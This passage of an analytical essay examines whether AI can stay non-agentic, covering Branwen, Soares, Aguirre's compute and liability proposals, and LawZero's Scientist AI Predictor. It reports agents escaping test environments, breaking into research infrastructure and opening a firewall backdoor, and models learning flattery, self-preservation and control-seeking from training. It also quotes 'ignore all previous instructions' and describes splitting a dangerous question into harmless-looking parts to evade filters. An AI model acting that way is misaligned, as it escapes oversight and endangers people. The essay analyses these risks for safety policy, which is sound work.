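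Branwen also points out that expert data has large gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so the data doesn't show what happens after them. A tool trained on such data might be safe in that it is not an agent, but dangerous because it fails as soon as conditions stop being routine. The weather models trained without strong storms had this weakness. But asking for data helps only if somebody can supply it. For a hazard that has never occurred, the system would need an experiment or a good simulation.

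He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it is a tool. This argument is correct but weak, because the difference might be tiny and the proof compares only performance. People who cannot check an agent also have to worry about what it might do with its extra options.

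Most of the actions on Branwen's list would not count as agency in Bengio and colleagues' sense. A network that concentrates on one part of a photo has no preference about the world outside the photo. The toxicologist's rule fits in a line of code, and she can run all ten tests herself. Branwen's examples show that choosing each step based on the last one helps, but people and a non-agentic system can also do this together. The examples count against the middle path only where the choices are too fast or too numerous for people to take part. AlphaGo played too many games against itself for people to take part, but all of them took place inside computers.

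### The price of waiting for approval

Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this rule, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the other parts come to take up most of the time.

Suppose a task needs 90 minutes of machine work and 10 minutes of human approval. Removing the approval saves 10 per cent of the time. If a better model then cuts the machine work to 9 minutes, the task takes 19 minutes with approval, and the person accounts for more than half of that. So as the AI improves, removing the person saves a larger share of the time, which gives the owner more reason to do it even if some decisions get worse. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where if a human overseer causes half the delay in each trade, no improvement to the algorithm can more than double the speed of trading.

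Involving people in decisions may eventually make the results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program proposed moves and the person picked among them, which still won games. Around 2007, according to Branwen, victories increasingly came from mistakes by the opposing human, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Chess suits his argument unusually well because the rules never change and every game shows who chose better, while people responding to an unfamiliar disease don't get such quick and clear feedback.

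He also thinks that customers want results, and that advice on how to get them is a poor substitute. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. This argument is convincing for commerce but less so for emergencies, where a health minister wants the outbreak to end but also has to answer for how it ended, and where the slowest step is often a trial or manufacturing.

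### Soares on long tasks

The claim in the title of Nate Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) would undermine the middle path even without competition. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). He says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, regardless of whether it has feelings. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they would start to talk about the goals of a blender that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

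Long real-world tasks involve repeated surprises. A system that drifted towards a new target at every obstacle would seldom finish such a task, so a system that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares concludes that being good at long tasks is more or less the same as wanting things in this sense. He also claims, with what he admits is less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers intended.

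A reviewer on the same forum restated the point by saying that safety researchers and investors react differently to the same limitation in language models. Safety researchers are relieved that the models do not seem to pursue long-term goals by themselves. Investors are disappointed that no model can found and run a company, and they are paying people to remove the limitation.

### What the replies deny

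The computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects Branwen's claim about intelligence. He thinks it is very hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence than training a model to predict a fixed body of data. He describes a chatbot such as GPT-3.5 as a huge predictive model, which used 99.9 per cent of the computation, with a light adapter that makes it useful. On this view, agents and tools would specialise in different things instead of competing, and both would rely mainly on the static model.

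That share has probably fallen a lot since GPT-3.5, because companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions. But even if Barak is right, his reply suggests only that a non-agentic system can be very intelligent. He does not deny that people will find agents useful and build them, and if the adapter is so light, turning a predictor into an agent is easy.

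Drexler accepts that agency brings some benefits but expects services with bounded tasks to win most of the business. This does not rebut Branwen's argument about speed, because a bounded service can also run without anyone's approval.

One answer to Soares is that designing something differs from carrying it out. A system that designs a vaccine has to overcome technical obstacles, such as a protein that folds the wrong way, while one that vaccinates a country has to deal with ministries, strikes and rumours. Soares's definition covers persistence in both tasks, but only in the second is it directed at people. He could reply that a hard enough design takes months of experiments, which also go wrong in unpredictable ways.

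Even if Soares's claim is right, people could supply the persistence by telling the system what happened after each setback and asking for a new plan. The person and the system together would then want the outcome in Soares's sense, though the system alone need not. The forum reviewer lists keeping humans in the loop as one of three ways out, "notwithstanding the economic and other pressures". Branwen's economic argument is about those pressures.

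| Reply | What it denies | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on static data does most of the work | That agency is the main source of intelligence | Agents are useful and cheap to make from predictors |
| Bounded services win the business | That customers will prefer general agents | Services gain from running without approval |
| Design differs from execution | That every long task requires steering the world | Some designs need long series of experiments |
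| People supply the persistence | That the AI itself must do the wanting | People are slow and expensive |

None of these replies answers the economic argument where speed matters most.

### A test that requires acting

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI systems learn by acting. It is a collection of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

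When the interactive reasoning benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, 2026). By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on that setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent.

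ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way. Astra kept notes in a private shorthand, recording where objects were and what each control did.

These results leave little doubt that AI can now learn by acting, at least in small worlds with fixed rules, but they do not compare an agent with an adviser. If Astra only recommended key presses and a person made them, the score would be the same, but play would take much longer. One of the games ran to at least 700 frames, which would take about two hours if each frame needed a key press and each press took ten seconds.

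Memory made a bigger difference than any of the model's later improvements. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes, which people can read. With an adapter that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent instead of 62.7. Even on the lowest reasoning setting, it scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter. This is a difficulty for Scientist AI, which is meant to remember nothing between queries. Its designers could have ordinary code save readable notes, but readable notes alone were clearly worse on this test.

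### Research tasks at OpenAI

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's November report on how often agents finish real research work, most of it programming and experiments on AI models.

| Task | Completed without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46 per cent in October, 23 per cent in March |
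| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35 per cent in October, 13 per cent in March |
| Watching training runs for problems | 79 per cent, August to October |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25 per cent, August to October |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone. The true improvement was larger than the rise if researchers started handing over harder tasks, and smaller if they learned which tasks agents are good at.

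The figures are also compatible with continued human direction. An agent that finishes 46 per cent of tasks unaided either fails or has help on the other 54 per cent. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. Besides contributing to these longer tasks, people still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continues to describe humans as "central to AI development".

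Autonomy saves researchers' attention. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. (This figure measures the time agents spent running, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as research output.) If agents stopped every ten minutes for an approval that took two minutes, a researcher overseeing that much agent work would face about 150 approvals a day and spend five hours on them. Approving every step becomes impractical well before the agents are good enough to work without help.

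Researchers clearly value the agents. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the typical OpenAI researcher would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, rather than have no such agents at all. The loose version of the middle path would instead require researchers to approve the agents' more important actions, and nobody asked them what they would give up to avoid that.

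Agents seem to need people most where success is hard to define. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave frontier agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The researchers concluded that agents could not yet do such work by themselves. The agents' earlier successes had mostly been on tasks whose results were easy to check. Hazard research looks more like open-ended research, since the first difficulty is often deciding which question to ask.

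### The search by 950 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes. If all the agents ran throughout, they did about 20,000 hours of work, or ten years for one person working full time. A search on this scale would be impossible if somebody had to approve each query.

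How much people contributed to the CRISPR-like discovery is disputed. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026).

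If Mestre is right, the discovery is a success for human direction, because people chose where to search and machines carried out the search. Anthropic's account implies that the agents needed less help than most scientists would have expected. The loose version of the middle path could accommodate either account, because searching a database changes nothing in the outside world and the agents could have used copies on a closed computer. In early October nobody knew what the enzymes did, and finding out would take laboratory work.

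Protein design provides a cleaner comparison. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports Anthropic's claim that its Mythos 5 model, working without human assistance, matched or beat skilled operators at choosing binding sites, running design software and "recovering from failures along the way". Recovering from failures is the persistence that Soares describes. But Anthropic compared the model with people, whereas the middle path would have the two work together. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most of the recent AI discoveries came in fields where checking is relatively fast.

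The evidence that acting helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that independence from people helps.

| Case | Does acting help? | Does autonomy from people help? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, since players can discover the rules only by trying things | It saves time; the score would be the same |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Very probably, since agents run code and respond to errors | It saves attention, but people still help with longer tasks |
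| Enzyme search | Yes, through thousands of hours of queries | Disputed |
| Protein design | Yes, in running software and recovering from failures | Unknown, without a test of people and model together |
| Advanced chess | Hardly relevant, since the work is calculation | Yes, once people mostly added mistakes |

### How far agents have displaced chatbots

Companies are adopting agents without waiting for better evidence. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who are not software developers. Inside OpenAI, nearly everyone used Codex, and it had largely replaced ChatGPT for work. More than 10 per cent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

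OpenAI's staff are an unusual group, and most of the researchers work for the company that sells the product. The researchers also report lower and more uneven adoption elsewhere. Still, people who had both a good chatbot and an agent mostly chose the agent, as Branwen predicted.

AI companies also want to sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, collects statements from OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google that promote agents as the next stage of the business. If a company sold only advice, its customers would have to do more of the work themselves.

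Agents could displace non-agentic systems in ordinary office work without displacing them in emergencies. A government could let agents book its officials' travel and still require a human decision before anyone closes a port. But it would have to keep the staff and habits needed to make such decisions. If officials spend years approving whatever the agents propose, few of them will know how to decide for themselves in an emergency.

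### Aguirre's limits and liability rules

If the market favours agents, the restriction has to be enforced from outside the market. Aguirre proposes combining liability, licensing and limits on computation.

The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into an AI system. Companies would report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody could put more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total into a system or run one faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. One firm makes the machines that etch the chips, and another manufactures most of the chips.

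Each chip could hold a secret key for signing messages and could be designed to run only with a licence that expires unless renewed. A regulator could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than 300 kilometres away.

Aguirre admits that the caps would weaken over time. In image recognition, the computation needed to reach a given performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, in five years a developer could do with 10²⁷ FLOP what takes about 10²⁹ today, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap.

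A bigger problem for the middle path is that a cap on computation limits a system's capability whether or not it is an agent. The cap would restrict a very large Scientist AI but permit a smaller model set up as an agent, with scaffolding and a bank account. Keeping AI non-agentic requires a rule about autonomy, and in Aguirre's plan that rule comes mainly from liability law.

Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the systems cause, even if the developers were not careless. Everyone responsible for the system would share the liability, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that the system is weak, narrow, passive or otherwise safe enough. A general adviser that takes no independent action would therefore be cheaper to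 insure than an agent, which would give it a commercial advantage.

Liability works less well for the largest harms. If an agent earns its maker an extra $500 million a year and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year, twice the gain. But a company worth $200 billion cannot pay more than that, so its expected loss is only $200 million a year and it still profits by selling the agent. Aguirre himself says that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks. He wants regulators to license the most capable systems before anyone builds them.

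An outsider can also add autonomy to a model later. Aguirre says regulators should assume people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model. The same applies to passivity, since the scaffolding that makes a model autonomous is ordinary software and needs no special chips. A safe harbour for the strongest general advisers would make sense only if the developer kept the model on its own computers and controlled what its outputs could trigger.

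A company can evidently restrict its most dangerous work when it wants to, but a narrow rule may mostly move the work elsewhere. According to OpenAI's September report, the company found in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, after signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it allowed work on Astra only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what this freed.

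### The Tool AI scenario and existing law

The Tool AI scenario from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, describes a world that has taken this route. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing researchers and economists, including Aguirre. In the scenario, people get many of the benefits they hope for from AGI through powerful systems with limited agency. Petrini and Erkers present it as plausible under certain conditions, not as a forecast.

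Nearly every expert the project interviewed preferred a future with Tool AI, at least for the near term. A commenter found this surprising, because banning AI agents had received one vote out of 39 in a survey he ran on the Effective Altruism Forum. A member of the project's team replied that people mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that keeps open the option of building AGI later. Both results could be right, because it is easier to like a world of tools than to support the ban that might be needed to keep it, and a permanent ban is harder to support than a temporary one.

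Existing law restricts autonomy only in particular uses. The European Union's data protection law gives people a qualified right not to have a machine alone make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed, though not in a treaty, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No law or international agreement appears to generally prohibit highly capable AI agents. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act does not treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, and that it exempts military AI.

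Pressure for stricter rules grew during 2026. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by companies, Kahn reports. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments, according to EconoTimes. The state wants a court to order safeguards, which might make agents safer to test but would not stop a company from selling them.

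### What one defector does to everyone else

Suppose two rival companies each decide whether to sell only advisers or to sell agents as well. The profits below are hypothetical, in billions of dollars a year, with the first company's profit listed first.

| | Second company sells advisers | Second company sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| First company sells advisers | 10 and 10 | 4 and 15 |
| First company sells agents | 15 and 4 | 7 and 7 |

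Each company earns more by selling agents whatever the other does, so both sell them and earn 7 billion each, instead of the 10 billion each would earn if neither did. An expected penalty of more than 5 billion would make selling agents the less profitable choice in every case. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so if inspectors catch only a quarter of violators, the fine must exceed 20 billion. Inspectors can find a giant data centre fairly easily, but an adviser and an agent can run on identical chips, so inspectors would also have to check what the system is connected to.

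The same reasoning applies to countries, which have no court above them to impose the fine. Aguirre thinks the competitors could stop racing if they came to believe that nobody can win. He compares this to the end of the Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders accepted that even an unanswered nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker. In the table, the only company selling agents would expect less than 10, because it shares the danger it creates. Each side would then have a reason to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do so.

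For now, a defector would have to be one of a few large developers to build the best agents. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the top models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored above 97 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in November, though the list does not separate the test setups. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model from a Chinese company that usually publishes its models for anyone to download, scored under 6 per cent in October. The gap may not last long, since the leading models scored below 1 per cent in March.

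Restraint by most developers lowers the risk of catastrophe even if one developer builds powerful agents anyway. Suppose ten developers could each build such agents, and each project has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6 per cent if all ten go ahead and 1 per cent if only one does. The one that goes ahead may well be the least careful of the ten, but even if its own risk is 5 per cent, the restraint of the others cuts the total from about 13 per cent to 5 per cent. The larger danger is that the others stop holding back once they see a rival getting ahead.

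How much protection the others lose depends on the hazard. A foreign company's agents do not make a vaccine less effective or an asteroid harder to deflect, so a country that relies on human-directed AI can still use it against disease and asteroids. The defector might even share a useful discovery. But the others' restraint does not protect them from hostile or runaway agents, because an agent that one developer releases can attack computers in every country, including those that never built one.

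## Whether a non-agentic system would stay non-agentic

An AI system meant only to give advice can begin to steer events even if a country follows its rules about agents. Training could give a question-answering system goals that nobody intended. A forecast can bring about the event it predicts, and a system asked for a plan can produce a dangerous one. A user can also write a short program that acts on the system's answers.

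### How training produces goals

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into real systems. That September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* attributed such behaviour to the way companies train their models.

A model that learns to imitate human writing also picks up the writers' patterns of pursuing goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make certain behaviour more likely, rewarding correct answers to problems they can check, completed tasks that involve software tools, and replies that human raters like. The rewards stop when training ends, but the model keeps behaving in the ways that earned them. When Bengio writes that such a system "seeks" something, he is describing only this learned behaviour and makes no claim about consciousness.

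The rewards don't exactly match what the developers want. Raters approve of true and helpful replies, but also of flattery, and they can't object to something the model has left out. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding whatever scores well, including methods their developers never considered. Bengio concludes that the way to predict how more capable agents will behave is to ask what a rational goal-seeker would do. It would usually try to keep running and gain control over its surroundings, because both help with almost any goal. He therefore expects this kind of misbehaviour to get worse as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

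LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls the result "implicit agency". As an example, it cites Alibaba researchers, who reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had connected to an outside address, in effect opening a backdoor in the company's firewall.

Bengio offers his account as hypotheses. The leading models have been trained by both imitation and reward, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the problem. Either way, the account applies to the chatbots and research assistants that are non-agentic only in the loose sense.

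### LawZero's case for a predictor without goals

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues try to remove both sources of goals from the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that reports probabilities.

The proposed way to prevent imitation is to rewrite the training data so that most sentences become records of who said what. For instance, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society said so in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Only measurements, the results of running programs and proven statements enter the data as plain facts. The Predictor has to estimate whether each claim is true by working out what would best explain all the records. A manipulative letter serves as evidence about its writer, and the Predictor isn't trained to write such letters.

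The proposed requirement of "consequence invariance" is meant to remove the effect of rewards. Training may compare the Predictor's probabilities only with a fixed set of data. The effects of its answers in the world may not influence training or the choice between versions of the Predictor.

Fornasiere and colleagues point out that the network starts with random settings, which are very unlikely to contain a coherent goal, and that training ideally ends with a reasoner that has no preferences. The paper's main theorem addresses the worry about what training might produce between these two points.

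The theorem calls a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, after a filter has removed those it judges harmful, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount. It sorts all possible Predictors into bands according to how far they are from the ideal. Let *r* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and *c* the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then

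chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ *c* × *r*.

If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous at the start, and training multiplied that share by no more than 1,000, the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

The argument depends on whether the two numbers really are small. The case for a small *r* is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, always in the dangerous direction. If each of the 10,000 errors had an independent chance of 1 in 100, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argues that agentic predictors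 occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

According to the paper, the figure is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because errors in a neural network often share a cause. A single mistaken belief, such as that a user's growing dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. The weather models trained without strong storms had no goals, yet they made the same mistake in storm after storm. If the data support the mistaken belief, the theorem offers no protection, because it measures danger by the best conclusion anyone could draw from the data.

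The argument for a small *c* is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on *c*, and nobody can calculate *c* or *r* for a real network. Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those of similar accuracy. The experiment could refute the claim that *r* is small if it found many dangerous Predictors, but it could not prove the claim.

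Even a Predictor with perfect consequence invariance could steer some outcomes. The paper describes a marker that moves left or right along a line, partly in response to the Predictor's published forecasts. An invariant Predictor cannot steer the marker to a point on the right, because it has to treat left and right alike. It could still steer the marker to the centre, because swapping left and right leaves the centre unchanged.

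The paper acknowledges other limits. It considers only one Predictor at a time, and several that interact might behave differently. A network might also hold beliefs that it cannot express in words, so its explanations would not reveal them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. It also says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is a stronger claim than the paper supports, because the paper's case for accuracy assumes almost unlimited data and computation.

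This is still a better argument than anyone has for a chatbot trained on approval, because that training plainly rewards effects on people. But LawZero has to build the system more or less from scratch, because starting from an existing language model would bring in the habits that the rewritten data are supposed to keep out. Critics mentioned by Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, say that the leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

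### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system without goals can still influence events, because people react to its predictions. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to forecast the result. He can make sure his forecast is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

An AI adviser cannot act directly, but its forecasts can have the same effect as actions. In a hypothetical case, a health ministry publishes the adviser's estimate of the chance that pharmacies will run out of an antiviral drug this month.

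| Published forecast | What people do | Actual chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 per cent | Buy as usual | 10 per cent |
| 50 per cent or more | Hoard the drug | 98 per cent |

Only two forecasts stay correct once people read them. If the ministry publishes 10 per cent, people stay calm and the chance is 10 per cent. If it publishes 98 per cent, people hoard and the chance is 98 per cent.

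Training the system on how its published forecasts turn out would favour the 98 per cent forecast, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. Under the logarithmic score, the average penalty is 0.14 bits for that forecast and 0.47 bits for the 10 per cent forecast. The favoured forecast is accurate, but publishing it causes pharmacies to run out, even though nobody wanted a shortage.

Fornasiere and colleagues propose to remove this incentive by asking only hypothetical questions during training. The trainers ask how likely a shortage would be if the published answer were 10 per cent, regardless of what the system would actually answer, then ask the same about 50 per cent, 98 per cent and so on. The Predictor in effect fills in the last column of the table, and is not rewarded for which row the ministry ends up in. Ordinary code then looks for forecasts that would still be accurate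 once published, and chooses between them by a written rule.

The choice of rule can change the outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the forecast that is least definite about the future, so that its consequences play no part in the choice. Bengio and colleagues would allow the code to pick the one with the lower predicted harm. Here both rules select 10 per cent. But if the chance of a shortage were 1 per cent when people were calm and 90 per cent when they hoarded, the first rule would presumably select 90 per cent, which is closer to even odds, and so cause a shortage. The second rule seems better for public warnings. It steers events, but officials can read and change it.

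Sometimes no forecast is right. Suppose the government would release its reserves if the forecast chance of a shortage were 50 per cent or more. The actual chance might then be 70 per cent after a forecast below that threshold and 5 per cent otherwise. Bengio and colleagues would choose the forecast that misses by the least, which here is just under 50 per cent and about 20 points too low. The ministry would do better to ask for both probabilities and the condition under which each applies.

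All this depends on answering the hypothetical questions accurately, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Records show how people reacted to the forecasts they saw, but not how they would have reacted to different ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest supplementing the training data with small artificial cases in which a forecast affects its own outcome, but these may not closely resemble how people in a frightened city would behave.

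The incentive to influence events can also return through ordinary management. After a year, an agency might compare five versions of the system and keep the one whose forecasts had come true most often. Some of that version's success may have come from influencing events, and choosing it on that basis rewards the influence. Bengio and colleagues allow users to consult the forecasting record when deciding how far to trust the system, but bar developers from using it to select the next version. That rule would be hard to justify to a minister after one version had done much better than the others.

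### When the best plan is a dangerous one

Officials facing a new hazard will ask for plans as well as forecasts. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argued that asking for plans is risky even if the system has no goals of its own. He reasoned that the best plan makes the most effective use of the available resources, including the AI itself, which may be the most capable resource its owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent that pursues that goal, and this becomes truer as the AI becomes more intelligent.

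The plan could turn the AI into an agent without saying so openly, as a side effect of something complicated. Or it could lead people to consult the AI so often, and follow it so regularly, that they carry out its decisions as an agent's hands would. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, makes the same objection to LawZero's design. Someone who asked how to cure cancer might receive a list of steps that included building an agent to do it.

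One commenter on Armstrong's post thought that telling the system to do a finite task and stop would solve the problem, because any agent it created would carry on and so violate the instruction. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop restricts the tool but not the plan it suggests.

Armstrong's claim about almost any goal is too broad. Making an agent takes time, money and permission, and some goals, such as improving a hospital's ventilation, can be achieved better in other ways. The argument is more convincing for large, open-ended goals such as ending a pandemic, where a capable agent could help with nearly every part of the work.

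Scientist AI partly addresses this problem because its Predictor only judges statements. A separate generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and it could propose plans too. Fornasiere and colleagues say the generator need not be trustworthy because the Predictor evaluates its output. They take this idea from theoretical computer science, where a weak but reliable verifier can check the claims of a powerful, untrusted prover. An official could ask the Predictor how likely a plan is to end the outbreak and how likely it is to leave an AI in control of the country's laboratories.

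A large search can defeat this check. If a program searches through a million plans, 100,000 of them harmful, and the Predictor detects 999 of every 1,000 harmful plans, 100 harmful plans will get through. If plans that seize resources also tend to work best, ranking the remaining plans by their chance of success will put many of those 100 near the top. This can happen even though the Predictor is not biased towards them, and a longer search will find more of them.

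The designers also have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say their definition can be imperfect because it affects only the filter and their analysis. This is reasonable when the filter checks a few ordinary answers. But a program that searches for the most effective plan the filter will accept is optimising against the definition, and is likely to find plans that cause kinds of harm the designers left out.

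People can reduce the danger by asking for more limited plans. For example, they might request ten different plans that existing agencies could carry out within a month without giving any AI new powers. These limits exclude the plan Armstrong had in mind, provided the agencies check that they are met, but they may also exclude the plan that would have saved the most lives.

### Turning answers into actions

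A system that outputs only probabilities can still be used to build an agent. Scaffolding can query the Predictor for the probability that each possible action would achieve a goal, carry out the likeliest one, and repeat the query with the result included.

The Predictor answers every question accurately and has no preference about the outcome. The user supplies the goal by writing it into the questions. The scaffolding keeps a record of past results, so the Predictor can serve an agent despite having no memory. Bengio and colleagues say that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not.

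People could also use the Predictor to imitate human writing. Bengio and colleagues argue that their version of the data keeps all the information in the original text, so in principle a program could use the Predictor to calculate the probability of each possible next word and build sentences from those probabilities. The sentences would again reflect the purposes of the people who wrote the original text.

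The critique *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* (2026) argues that LawZero's guarantee applies to the Predictor without scaffolding. Keeping the scaffolding off depends on a commitment by the people who govern the system, and no theorem about training can prove that they will honour it. The critique is a draft that LessWrong automatically rejected under its ban on text written with AI, but its main argument is sound. It discusses the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, who accept the same limit in their later paper.

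The draft is less convincing about the group's earlier theorem on filtering out harmful actions. That theorem requires the system to consider the true theory of the world among its candidates. According to the draft, checking this is as hard as showing that the system is safe, which makes the argument circular. But the ideal Scientist AI meets this condition by design, unless nobody could write down the true theory. The draft's objection does hold for real systems, which can only approximate the ideal.

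LawZero intends to build agents. Its press release describes agentic extensions as a current research direction. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the same mathematics could produce an agent with similar guarantees. Such an agent would answer what Wiblin describes as the biggest practical objection until recently, that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one. It might be much safer than today's agents, though the 2026 paper leaves the safety case for it to future work. Relying on it would mean giving up the strict version of the middle path.

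Whoever runs the Predictor's computers can limit what users build by requiring auditors to read any scaffolding before it runs, and by watching for long series of questions that list actions and report results. An agent that compared 50 actions at each of 200 steps would ask 10,000 questions, which is easy to notice. But a legitimate research cycle has the same pattern, because it also lists options and feeds back results. None of these controls apply if someone steals a copy of the model.

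### Misuse and the proposed filters

Someone planning an attack needs only accurate answers to scientific questions, not scaffolding. Developers train ordinary chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but the Predictor gets no such training. LawZero says the Predictor's training doesn't make it flatter users or scheme, but doesn't make it morally good either.

Fornasiere and colleagues accept that governments and developers will have to restrict access to the full system. They propose a public interface that takes questions only in "fact mode", the form used in the training data only for known facts. Users could ask whether a statement about the world is true, but not what an expert would do in their place. A second copy of the system would act as the filter.

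LawZero expects common tricks for getting around a chatbot's safeguards to work less well on a non-agentic system. If someone types "ignore all previous instructions", the system treats it as a record that somebody wrote those words. This is an advantage over a model trained to follow instructions, but Bengio and colleagues claim only partial robustness against deliberate attacks, and their safety argument does not cover such attacks.

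An attacker could divide a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. The filter compares the odds of harm with and without each answer. If it permits any answer that raises the odds by up to 5 per cent, a hundred such answers could multiply the odds by about 131 (1.05¹⁰⁰). Bengio and colleagues recognise that answers that are safe individually may be unsafe together. They mention giving each deployment a risk budget that every answer draws on. This would help against one persistent user, but less against a group whose members ask separately and combine what they learn.

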